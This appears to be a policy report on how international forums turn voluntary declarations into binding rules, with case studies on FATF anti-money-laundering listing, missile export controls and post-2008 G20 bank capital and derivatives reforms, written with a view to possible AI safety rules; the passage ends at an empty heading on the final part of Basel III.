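# How well the G7, G20, OECD, ITU and UN turn declarations into binding technology rules

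## How international forums bind states

Governments negotiate common rules on technology and finance in a few standing forums. Five of them could plausibly set rules for artificial intelligence (AI): the Group of Seven (G7), the Group of Twenty (G20), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the United Nations (UN). The G7 and G20 are clubs of leaders and ministers, while the OECD, the ITU and the UN are organisations with founding treaties, budgets and permanent staff. All five have published voluntary texts on AI.

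Lawyers use the term soft law for declarations, principles, recommendations and standards that states endorse without legal obligation. Some soft-law texts later harden, meaning that they become part of a treaty or of national or regional law. The forums in this report have dealt with bank capital, bribery, radio interference, human cloning and blinding lasers, with very uneven results. Those cases offer some evidence on whether AI safety rules could harden, and in which forum.

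### The path of a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It can have many titles. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists agreements, conventions, charters, protocols and even some declarations, all of which can bind states in the same way. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1980) sets out the procedure for making treaties.

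Once the negotiators have a text, they adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent to adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many forums choose consensus, which lets a single member government block adoption by objecting.

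The next step, signature, does not bind a state to the terms of most large treaties, but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, at least until it has made clear that it will not join. Ratification binds the state to the treaty's terms. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. In the United States, a formal treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, note that some treaties have sat in a Senate committee for decades. They also think people exaggerate this obstacle. A president can put some agreements to a simple majority of both houses or conclude them alone, and in a British-style system the government usually controls the parliament that has to approve the treaty. A state that did not sign can accede later,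 with the same effect as ratifying.

A multilateral treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state, which can then hold up the treaty for everyone else. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that consented to it. This process can take years. States finished negotiating the Vienna Convention in 1969 and Britain ratified it in June 1971, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A related 1986 convention, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

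Once a treaty is in force, Articles 26 and 27 of Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) require the parties to perform it in good faith and bar them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. States can limit their obligations through reservations or withdrawal. A reservation is a statement, made on signing or joining, that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. The Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they contradict its purpose, and a party that doesn't object within twelve months is normally treated as having accepted. Most modern treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give twelve months' notice.

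### Declarations, recommendations and standards

Most of what the five forums produce never enters this process. According to the UN guide, governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to announce aspirations, not create obligations, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Some declarations are treaties, however, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong. A recommendation is advice from an organisation to its members, who may have to discuss or report on it but need not follow it. A technical standard is a detailed specification, such as a format for video calls, which companies follow because their products must work with everyone else's.

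Nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties in the United States, according to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, for which Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) built two databases with more than 3,000 such agreements. Many of the most consequential recent American agreements were nonbinding in whole or in large part. Nonbinding agreements also escaped most of the scrutiny that binding ones get, because for a long time no law required the executive to report them systematically to Congress.

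### Binding and enforceable

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state has accepted as law, by treaty or through its own legislation. An enforceable commitment is one that others can penalize a state for breaching, whether or not it is legally binding. Commitments often have one of these properties without the other.

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer bound its parties, but most of its commitments were in general, even hortatory language, as *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out, and no institution with independent authority backed them. Commitments that vague would have been hard to breach, and a government that did breach them would have faced no ready penalty.

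SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles and bombers, is the reverse case. President Carter signed it but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not ratify the treaty either. Reagan nonetheless promised to respect the limits for as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer record that both sides complied for several years. They did so without a ratified treaty because each knew that if it broke the limits, the other would stop observing them too.

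Formal treaties mostly depend on the same kind of self-help. They seldom provide for sanctions, and when they do, the sanctions tend to be mild and to apply only to the future. Even the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels can rule against a government, has no enforcement power of its own. Instead, a panel authorises the winning state to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. In practice, then, a rule's force depends on what other states can do to a violator. They can use peer review, in which members inspect each other's laws and practice and usually publish what they find. They can apply stronger pressure by withholding market access, the permission to sell, bank or operate in another country.

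### What each forum can do

The five forums differ in breadth (how many states take part, and whether they include the ones that matter for the problem) and in decisiveness (how quickly and precisely they can agree on a rule). The UN has two rows because its General Assembly and Security Council have quite different powers.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Secretariat | Legal power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
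| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the European Union (EU) also takes part | Consensus | None; the presidency rotates each year | None. It has no charter and cannot make law |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | None; the presidency rotates each year | None. It has no charter and cannot make law |
| OECD | 38 countries at the end of 2025, mostly rich democracies | Agreement of all members; an abstention does not block a text, which then does not apply to the abstainer | Permanent, in Paris | Decisions bind members and Recommendations do not; it can also host treaty negotiations |
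| ITU | 194 countries | One vote per country, though conferences try for consensus | Permanent, in Geneva | Its Radio Regulations and International Telecommunication Regulations have treaty force; its technical standards are voluntary |
| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; many texts pass by consensus | Permanent, in New York | It recommends; it can also adopt a treaty text and open it for signature |
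| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five of them permanent | Nine votes, with no veto from a permanent member | Shares the UN's | Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can bind every UN member |

The United States belongs to all five forums, while China belongs to the G20, the ITU and the UN but not to the G7 or the OECD.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter deals with threats to peace, and the Security Council mostly uses it for sanctions and military mandates against particular countries. Occasionally the Council has used it to make rules for all states. In 2004, Resolution 1540 ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, and no state had to ratify it. On paper, this is the fastest way for any of the five forums to make a universal rule, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each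 veto its use.

### Why states choose soft law

Abbott and colleagues provide the standard way to describe how "legal" an arrangement is, using three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes over it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, is high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. Technical standards are precise, but they aren't legally binding and delegate no authority to third parties. The G7 scores low on all three dimensions, and their table lists it in the same row as the balance of power.

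They leave compliance out of the definition on purpose, since otherwise nobody could ask whether legal form improves it.

Two members of that team, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, later asked when states prefer hard law to soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise the answer in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has more serious consequences, so it suits problems where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating is tempting. But it requires long and fierce bargaining, takes away some sovereignty in sensitive areas, and produces rules that are difficult to change. Soft law is easier to negotiate and to revise as states learn, which makes it attractive for governing a technology that nobody fully understands yet.

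Guzman and Meyer find the popularity of soft law strange. They write that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign a legally unenforceable contract with its major suppliers, yet states routinely make such agreements on important matters. They offer four explanations. The simplest is coordination. If everyone gains by following the same rule, a non-binding text that states the rule is enough.

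Their second explanation concerns the losses that punishment causes. When a court orders a firm to pay damages, one side gains what the other loses. When a state loses its reputation or suffers retaliation, no one gains what it loses, and retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. Hard law deters more violations but increases the parties' combined loss from each one that still occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation does 10 units of joint harm, and the punishment destroys another 2 under soft law or 12 under hard law. If hard law cuts the chance of a violation from 30% to 20%, the expected loss rises from 3.6 units (0.3 × 12) to 4.4 (0.2 × 22), and the parties do better with soft law. If it cuts the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 2.2, and they do better with a treaty.

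The third explanation applies when states doubt that today's rule will suit future conditions. Soft law lets one state, or a group of them, depart from the rule more easily and pull the others towards a new version without a formal renegotiation. The risk is that it also makes cheating easier. The fourth explanation concerns international courts and organisations. Their nonbinding interpretations of binding rules shape what every party expects, including parties that would never have agreed to those interpretations in a negotiation.

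In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) separates three things that the word "hard" tends to blur: whether an agreement is legally binding, how much policy change it demands, and what monitoring and sanctions it provides for. Raustiala treats the last two as matters of degree but legality as either present or absent. Abbott and Snidal, by contrast, would call a vague treaty soft. Raustiala's usage is more practical for counting how often voluntary texts became law, because one can look up whether and when a state ratified an agreement, but not how soft the agreement is.

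Guzman and Meyer share Raustiala's view that soft law will in many circumstances change behaviour more than hard law, because a state that agrees to leave a text nonbinding can ask for stronger commitments in return. If they are right, a forum that turns many declarations into treaties may be writing treaties that require little of states, and counting those treaties could overstate the forum's influence.

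### Four routes from soft to hard

The most familiar way to make a declaration binding is to follow it with a treaty in the same forum. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of aspirations. In 1966 it adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which turned many of those aspirations into legal obligations. The Covenant entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration. Starting with a binding but vague treaty can be quicker. The Montreal Protocol, for example, followed the ozone convention by two years.

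A treaty in another forum can also give a voluntary standard legal consequences. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two UN agencies, issues voluntary food standards. In 1995 a WTO agreement made them a benchmark. They remained voluntary, but a government with stricter import rules may have to defend those rules scientifically before a trade panel. Shaffer and Pollack warn that delegates bargain harder over a voluntary text once they know that somebody may enforce it.

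In the third route, governments copy a forum's text into national law without a treaty. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote that its conclusions "do not, and were never intended to, have legal force" (quoted in Raustiala), but governments put its 1988 capital standard into their banking rules.

The fourth way to bind states is to restrict access to markets. Under the Kimberley Process, a scheme without a treaty that began in 2003 to curb the trade in rebel-mined diamonds, participating governments allow imports of rough diamonds only from one another. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of the Congo, which could not account for the origin of its exports, and the country lost its legal market for rough diamonds. A government that risks losing its market has good reason to write the rules into its own law, even if it disagrees with them.

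Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law leads to hard law mainly where powerful states already agree, although much of the scholarship treats it as a step towards hard law. Where the United States and the EU disagree, as they did for years over genetically modified food, each takes its position to whichever forum favours it. Governments also use new soft law to undermine existing rules as well as to prepare new ones.

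Five facts allow a comparison between cases as different as radio spectrum and bank capital:

1. the first voluntary text and its date;
2. the binding rule, if there is one, and its date;
3. the number of states it covers;
4. the means of enforcement;
5. what happened when a major power refused or left.

The major power has a separate entry because it can avoid or limit its obligations at many stages. It can object when the forum adopts the text, sign but never ratify, join with reservations, or withdraw years later.

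## The G7: money laundering standards and missile export controls

The G7 cannot make law, but in the late 1980s its governments started two control schemes that still operate, neither of them based on a treaty. In 1987 they announced common limits on missile exports, called the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In 1989 they created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legitimate income. People who want an international body for AI safety often propose copying FATF, because nearly every government has written FATF's voluntary standards into national law.

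| | FATF | MTCR |
|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | 40 Recommendations, 1990 | Guidelines and control list, 1987 |
| Binding rule | No treaty; national laws, and an EU directive in 1991 | No treaty; national export laws, and a US sanctions law in 1990 |
| States covered | 38 member countries and territories; more than 200 have committed to the standards | 35 members |
| Means of enforcement | Peer review, public lists and the reaction of banks | Export licensing by each member; US sanctions on foreign firms |
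| When a major power refused or left | FATF suspended Russia in 2023 but did not blacklist it | China remains outside; the United States has loosened its own reading of the rules |

### Forty recommendations

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in July 1989, when they were mainly worried about laundered drug money. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force – Thirty Years* (2019), they asked it to examine laundering techniques, review what governments were already doing and set out further measures. Australia and seven Western European countries also joined the work at the start.

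FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990) set out the 40 Recommendations, which advised governments to make money laundering a crime, to have banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and to help with each other's investigations. The EU put much of this into a binding directive the following year. FATF extended its standards to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and then to the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

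The Recommendations have never been binding under international law, and for a decade FATF relied on peer pressure to spread them. Its members considered blacklists early on but rejected them. In 2000 they changed their minds, and within two years they had publicly named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. The present system of lists dates from 2010.

### From evaluation to listing

FATF's peer reviews are called mutual evaluations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the stages. FATF's secretariat settles the timetable with the government at least six months before the evaluators visit. The team usually has five experts, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and someone from law enforcement, and spends about ten working days in the country. The plenary, FATF's meeting of all members, discusses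 the team's report at least 27 weeks after the visit. The government can contest the draft, but the plenary decides the final text.

The report gives a country two sets of ratings. The technical ratings measure its laws and institutions against each of the 40 Recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. The effectiveness ratings measure, from high to low, how well it achieves eleven practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate their money. A government can earn good technical ratings by passing laws and still rate poorly on effectiveness.

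A country with too many poor marks becomes a candidate for listing and normally gets a year to fix the worst problems. If it falls short, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", or grey list. The grey list had 18 entries after the October 2026 plenary, down from 22, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026). The black list, for countries that have made too little effort, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, while Myanmar faces only extra checks, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

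Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, and any harm to a listed country comes from how banks respond. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained that banks react because national regulators fine those that fail to check risky customers. These fines came to almost $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore need a way to rank countries by risk, and FATF's list is public, clear and easy to put into a computer model. Customers in a listed country face more questions, slower payments and higher charges, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country's banks. Local banks, which seldom ask for stricter regulation, then press their government for it.

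Monaco has recently been through the whole process. Evaluators from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-laundering committee, visited in early 2022, and the committee published a critical report in January 2023. Monaco passed new laws, but FATF still grey-listed it in June 2024. The action plan mostly called for results, such as more requests to foreign authorities to find and seize criminal assets, and stiffer penalties for laundering. In June 2026 FATF gave the reforms a preliminary pass, subject to another inspection (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It removed Monaco from the list on 30 October, 28 months after listing it and more than four and a half years after the evaluators' first visit (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

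Other governments move more slowly. Every deadline in Vietnam's ten-point plan had expired by May 2025. At the meeting that released Monaco, FATF warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps if it saw no concrete progress by February 2027.

### Did listing change laws?

Terrorist financing allows a rough comparison between a binding UN order and a nonbinding FATF list. In September 2001 the UN Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to order every state to make terrorist financing a crime. By Morse's count, only about 20 countries had a strong law against it in 2009. FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010, and about six years later more than 100 countries had such a law.

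*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) attributes much of this change to the list. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF would go on to list had a strong law, compared with about a fifth of the others. Almost all of them adopted one within five years of being listed, while an unlisted country had only about a 25% probability of doing so over the same span. In the UCLA Burkle Center talk, Morse said listed countries were eight times as likely to act. Those that depended most on cross-border banking moved fastest, which is consistent with the idea that they feared for their banks. Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, took longer than many listed countries.

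The comparison is good evidence that listing as a whole works, but weaker evidence that the financial threat is the reason. Listed governments also receive bad publicity, a diagnosis, a written plan and a deadline, while unlisted governments get much less of this. The plan may require the very law that Morse counts.

### Does listing cost money?

Economists disagree about how much a listing hurts. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows, such as American interest rates and the local exchange rate, they used lasso, a statistical method that picks the most useful control variables out of a large set. They estimate that listing reduced capital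 inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, which would be $760 million a quarter for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. Their simpler before-and-after charts show inflows recovering fairly soon after the initial drop.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed, and got a much smaller figure, with banking and capital inflows falling by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication, since banks can start to pull back during an evaluation, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After delisting, countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

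Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that markets punish listed countries at all. In later work they reran Morse's analysis of bank lending. Gaps in the data had reduced the original sample to 656 observations, in which listing was associated with a fall in lending of about 14%. When they dropped the control variables and used 2,680 observations, the effect shrank to 2% or 3% and they could not distinguish it from zero. They also found no fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. They argue that banks have better information than FATF's lists, including commercial services that profile individual clients. On their account, governments change their laws because they expect markets to punish them, although markets mostly do not.

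A modest loss seems more likely than a very large one or none, at least for emerging economies that are open to trade, where Lagarda and Verastegui find the effect concentrated. The IMF figure looks too high to use as a rule of thumb. The true size of the loss may matter little in the short run, since a finance minister acts on the loss that officials and bankers predict. It would matter more if governments came to believe they could stay on the list without much harm.

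### Does it reduce crime?

Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the anti-money laundering system takes away less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Both estimates depend on guesses about the size of the criminal economy, which nobody can observe directly. They also count only recovered money, so they leave out crimes that people abandon because the proceeds would be too hard to hide.

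FATF's defenders have no good measure of that deterrence either. Participants at an October 2026 summit of banks, officials and campaigners reached a similar conclusion. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) records annual compliance spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars, small confiscations and a preventive effect that nobody measures. The evidence on terrorism is slightly better. Morse finds fewer and less deadly attacks after countries adopt comprehensive laws against terrorist financing, but says this does not establish that the laws caused the decline, because a government worried enough to pass them is probably taking other measures against terrorism too.

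FATF has therefore shown that a voluntary text can change national laws around the world. After more than thirty years, it is still largely unknown whether those laws achieve their purpose.

### Few rule-makers, many rule-takers

Most of the countries that follow the Recommendations had no part in writing them. Morse calls the system "very unequal" and gives the example of Fiji, whose government could reasonably question why it needs elaborate laws against a crime that is rare there. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) argues that the listing process has implicit biases and disproportionately affects developing countries. Listing can also harm people who have nothing to do with finance. An analysis of Africa in Just Security describes donors and banks that treat a whole listed country as high-risk and delay or stop payments to aid projects and civic groups.

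FATF answers that nonmembers take part through nine regional bodies, including MONEYVAL. Members of these bodies evaluate one another and can send delegates to FATF meetings. That gives them a voice, but they committed to standards that already existed, and some did so under pressure. Austria's Ministry of Finance writes in *Financial Action Task Force* that countries with inadequate rules come under political pressure. FATF has made some concessions, deciding in 2024 to focus its listing process on countries with larger financial sectors and to pursue the poorest only where they pose a significant risk.

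Powerful members have faced less pressure. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies. To fix this, Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. FATF has never grey-listed the United States. FATF evaluators returned in March 2026 (FATF/APG/CFATF, *Mutual Evaluation Report of the United States*, 2026). FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not blacklisted it despite Ukraine's repeated requests. FATF works by consensus, and some members trade heavily with Russia.

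### Crypto-assets

Customers can move crypto-assets across borders in minutes without a bank, and a trading firm can relocate to avoid a country's rules. In 2019 FATF set out how Recommendation 15, on new technologies, applies to crypto firms. Countries should license or register these firms, supervise them and impose the "travel rule", which banks already followed for wire transfers. Under this rule, a firm that sends crypto for a customer must pass the names and account details of the sender and the recipient to the recipient's firm. The rule works badly while only some countries have it, because the recipient's firm may not be equipped to receive the information.

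Seven years later, FATF's seventh *Targeted Update* on crypto-assets (2026) reported that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed travel rule legislation, up from 73% in 2025, and that 11 more jurisdictions were working on it. Notabene's *93% of jurisdictions have Travel Rule in Force or in Progress* (2026) gives the 83% as 91 out of 109. The 2025 figure was 85 out of 117, so the smaller total accounts for much of the percentage increase.

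Enforcement is well behind legislation. *FATF Finds Travel Rule Enforcement Lagging in 2026 VASP Update* (Richard M., 2026) reports that 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law had never issued a finding against a crypto firm or taken any other supervisory action over the rule. Partly for this reason, FATF decided in October 2026 to start targeted reviews of jurisdictions with significant crypto activity. It will publish results in June and October 2027, 品傳媒 reports. The reviews need not cover many jurisdictions, as FATF estimated in 2025 that the ones it was tracking for this purpose accounted for about 98% of the world crypto market.

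FATF already had evaluators, lists and a nervous banking industry when crypto arrived, so it could extend an existing standard to the new technology quickly, without renegotiating a treaty. Most governments legislated within seven years, but most of the supervisors with a travel rule to enforce have yet to use it. Grey-listing may also push some business into crypto. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that when formal payments become more expensive, people can switch to stablecoins, crypto-assets whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar.

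### Missile exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime has much less formal structure than FATF. On 16 April 1987 the G7 governments announced that they would follow the same guidelines when deciding whether to license missile technology exports. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and later extended the aim to chemical and biological weapons. The regime has no secretariat or inspectors, and the guidelines leave every licensing decision to the exporting government.

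The control list has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. It also covers their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Members are supposed to refuse these exports except on rare occasions, and never to export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive equipment, much of it with civilian uses, and some smaller or shorter-range systems. Governments judge these exports case by case.

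Members put the list into their own export laws, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence commits an offence at home. Companies in non-member countries face pressure from a 1990 American law, which requires the president, with some exceptions, to penalise foreign companies that trade in listed technology against the guidelines. The penalty is usually a ban of at least two years on receiving US government contracts and export licences. In 1992 the United States used the law against the Russian space agency Glavkosmos and the Indian Space Research Organisation over a sale of rocket engine technology. Russia agreed the next year to supply finished engines without the technology to build them, and joined the regime in 1995.

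The regime's membership grew from seven to 35, with India the latest to join, in 2016. Argentina and South Africa gave up missile programmes in the process of joining. But the regime did not stop North Korea, Iran or Pakistan from building long-range missiles, and North Korea, which had accepted no limits, sold missiles and technology to the other two. Growth also made the rules harder to change, because members decide by consensus and any one of them, including Russia, can block a revision of the list.

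China has never been a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies in 1991 over missile technology transfers to Pakistan and lifted the sanctions in 1992, after China promised to observe the regime's guidelines. The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993 over further transfers and lifted them after China made another promise in 1994. In 2002 China issued its own missile export controls and control list, modelled on the regime's list. It applied to join in 2004, but members, including the United States, doubted its record and did not admit it. American pressure led to China's promises and eventually to its export control law, but other governments have no agreed way to check how China applies that law.

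The United States helped to found the regime but has since come to oppose its treatment of drones. A large armed drone such as the Reaper falls under Category I, because the 1987 definition treats it much like a cruise missile. The United States therefore refused some sales to friendly governments, several of which bought Chinese drones instead. It tried and failed to persuade the other members to relax the definition. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In January 2025 the Biden administration made it easier to approve Category I exports to close partners. In September 2025 the second Trump administration began to review large military drones as it reviews fighter aircraft, without the presumption against export that applies to missiles. The text of the guidelines did not change, and the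 other members had no procedure for overruling the American interpretation.

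## The G20: bank capital and derivatives rules after 2008

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its national leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and the American government rescued the insurer AIG. They met again in London in April 2009 and in Pittsburgh that September, where they declared the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation. Two of the promises they made there are specific enough to check. They said they would make banks hold more capital and regulate the market in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

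Two-day summits were too short for heads of government to draft banking rules, so they gave the work to specialist bodies. In London they replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a small group founded by the G7 in 1999, with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which included every G20 country. The FSB coordinates finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and territories, and reports to the G20 on each jurisdiction's progress. Leaders assigned the capital rules to the Basel Committee, which had written the 1988 capital standard. The committee also admitted the remaining G20 countries in 2009, and now has 27 member jurisdictions.

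| | Bank capital | Derivatives clearing |
|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | Pittsburgh summit statement, September 2009; Basel III standard, December 2010 | Pittsburgh summit statement, September 2009 |
| Binding rule | No treaty; national and EU laws, from 2013 | No treaty; national and EU laws, from 2012 |
| States covered | All 27 Basel Committee jurisdictions for the core rules; about 80% for most of the final package | 17 of the FSB's 24 jurisdictions in 2022 |
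| Means of enforcement | National supervisors police the banks; the Committee grades its members' rules in public | National regulators police the traders; the FSB publishes progress counts |
| When a major power refused or left | The United States had not finalised the last part by early December 2026; the UK and the EU delayed theirs | The EU began mandatory clearing more than three years late and paid no penalty |

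Like the Basel Committee, the FSB cannot bind a government. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) notes that, under the FSB's charter, its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". FSB members must, however, undergo peer review. The main advantage of both bodies is that the officials who negotiate a standard often work for the agencies that will apply it at home.

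### One rule from summit to bank

A bank funds its loans with deposits, borrowing and its shareholders' money. When loans go bad, the shareholders lose first, so a bank with more of their money can survive bigger losses. Before the crisis, the international minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, was only 2% of a bank's assets, adjusted for risk.

In Pittsburgh the leaders asked for better capital rules by the end of 2010. The Basel Committee's overseers settled the main numbers in September 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November, and the Committee published the full standard, Basel III, in December. It raised the minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank may dip into the buffer, but it must then limit its dividends and bonuses. The ratio is:

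common equity ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

To get the bottom figure, the bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that the rules set higher for riskier assets. Suppose an American bank has $100 billion of assets, made up of $20 billion in US government bonds, $40 billion in ordinary home loans and $40 billion in loans to companies. Under the American rules in force in 2026, the weights are 0%, 50% and 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are therefore 0 + 20 + 40 = $60 billion, and it needs $4.2 billion of common equity to meet the full 7%. If it holds exactly that amount and then writes off $1.5 billion of company loans, its equity falls to $2.7 billion, its risk-weighted assets fall to $58.5 billion and its ratio drops to about 4.6%. The bank is still above the minimum but has almost used up its buffer.

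A government can reduce the capital its banks need by lowering the risk weights, without changing the 7% requirement. In March 2026 American regulators proposed cutting the weight on company loans from 100% to 95% for all but the largest banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the weight on a home loan worth 60% to 80% of the property would be 35%. If all the example bank's home loans were in that range, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $52 billion and the equity it needs to $3.64 billion. The law firm puts the average reduction for banks of this size at only about 3%, and considers the new mortgage weights broadly in line with the international standard. But a government could use the same method to undercut the standard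 quietly.

Members were to phase in the new ratio between January 2013 and January 2019. The United States and the EU adopted their rules in 2013 and applied them to large banks from January 2014. A bank that breaks these rules breaks national or EU law, and its supervisor can restrict its business or close it. By 2019 members had generally adopted the core of Basel III on time, although progress on the G20's other financial reforms was uneven, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Progress Report on G20 Financial Regulatory Reforms* (2019).

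The Basel Committee then compares the national rules with the standard, lists the differences and gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed the risk-based capital rules of every member. Risk.net, a trade publication, reported in *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* that national authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws the Committee had found in their versions of Basel III.

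A government that refuses to correct its rules faces little more than embarrassment. In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because they exempted many derivatives trades with non-financial companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. Reviews of the remaining Basel III rules started in 2025 and will run until 2030, twenty years after the Committee first published the standard.

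### Derivatives: the end-2012 deadline

Before the crisis, most derivatives were private contracts between two firms. In an interest-rate swap, for example, one bank might pay another a fixed rate for ten years and receive a variable rate in return. If either bank fails, the other can lose whatever the contract was still worth. In September 2008 regulators could not tell which firms would lose money, or how much, if Lehman or AIG defaulted.

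In central clearing, a clearing house takes over both sides of a contract, collects collateral from each party and updates the amounts as prices move. If a bank defaults, the clearing house uses that bank's collateral first and then a fund to which all its members contribute. In Pittsburgh the leaders promised central clearing of all standardised derivatives by the end of 2012. They also promised that firms would report their trades to central databases and, where appropriate, trade on exchanges or electronic platforms.

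G20 members missed the clearing deadline by years. The futures industry's trade body, FIA (2015), reported that only China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States required clearing for at least one type of swap in July 2015. The EU's requirement took effect in June 2016, partly delayed by a dispute with the United States over whether to accept each other's clearing houses. The two sides settled that dispute in February 2016.

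By 2018, 18 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions had comprehensive standards for deciding which derivatives must be cleared, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Report on Progress of Over-The-Counter Derivatives Market Reforms*. The FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022) counts 17 with clearing requirements in force, unchanged from a year earlier. The two reports word the measure differently, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a country repealed its rules. Ten years after the deadline, about a quarter of the members had not kept the promise.

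By 2020, 23 of the 24 jurisdictions had comprehensive requirements for reporting trades, but the number with comprehensive requirements for trading on platforms stayed at 13 from 2018 to 2022. Reporting a trade costs little, whereas clearing ties up collateral and platform trading exposes a bank's prices to competition. This may explain much of why reporting rules spread further than the other two.

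The counts also understate the reform, because the members with clearing rules include the United States, the EU countries, Japan and China. The largest markets changed, though later than the leaders had promised.

### The final part of Basel III

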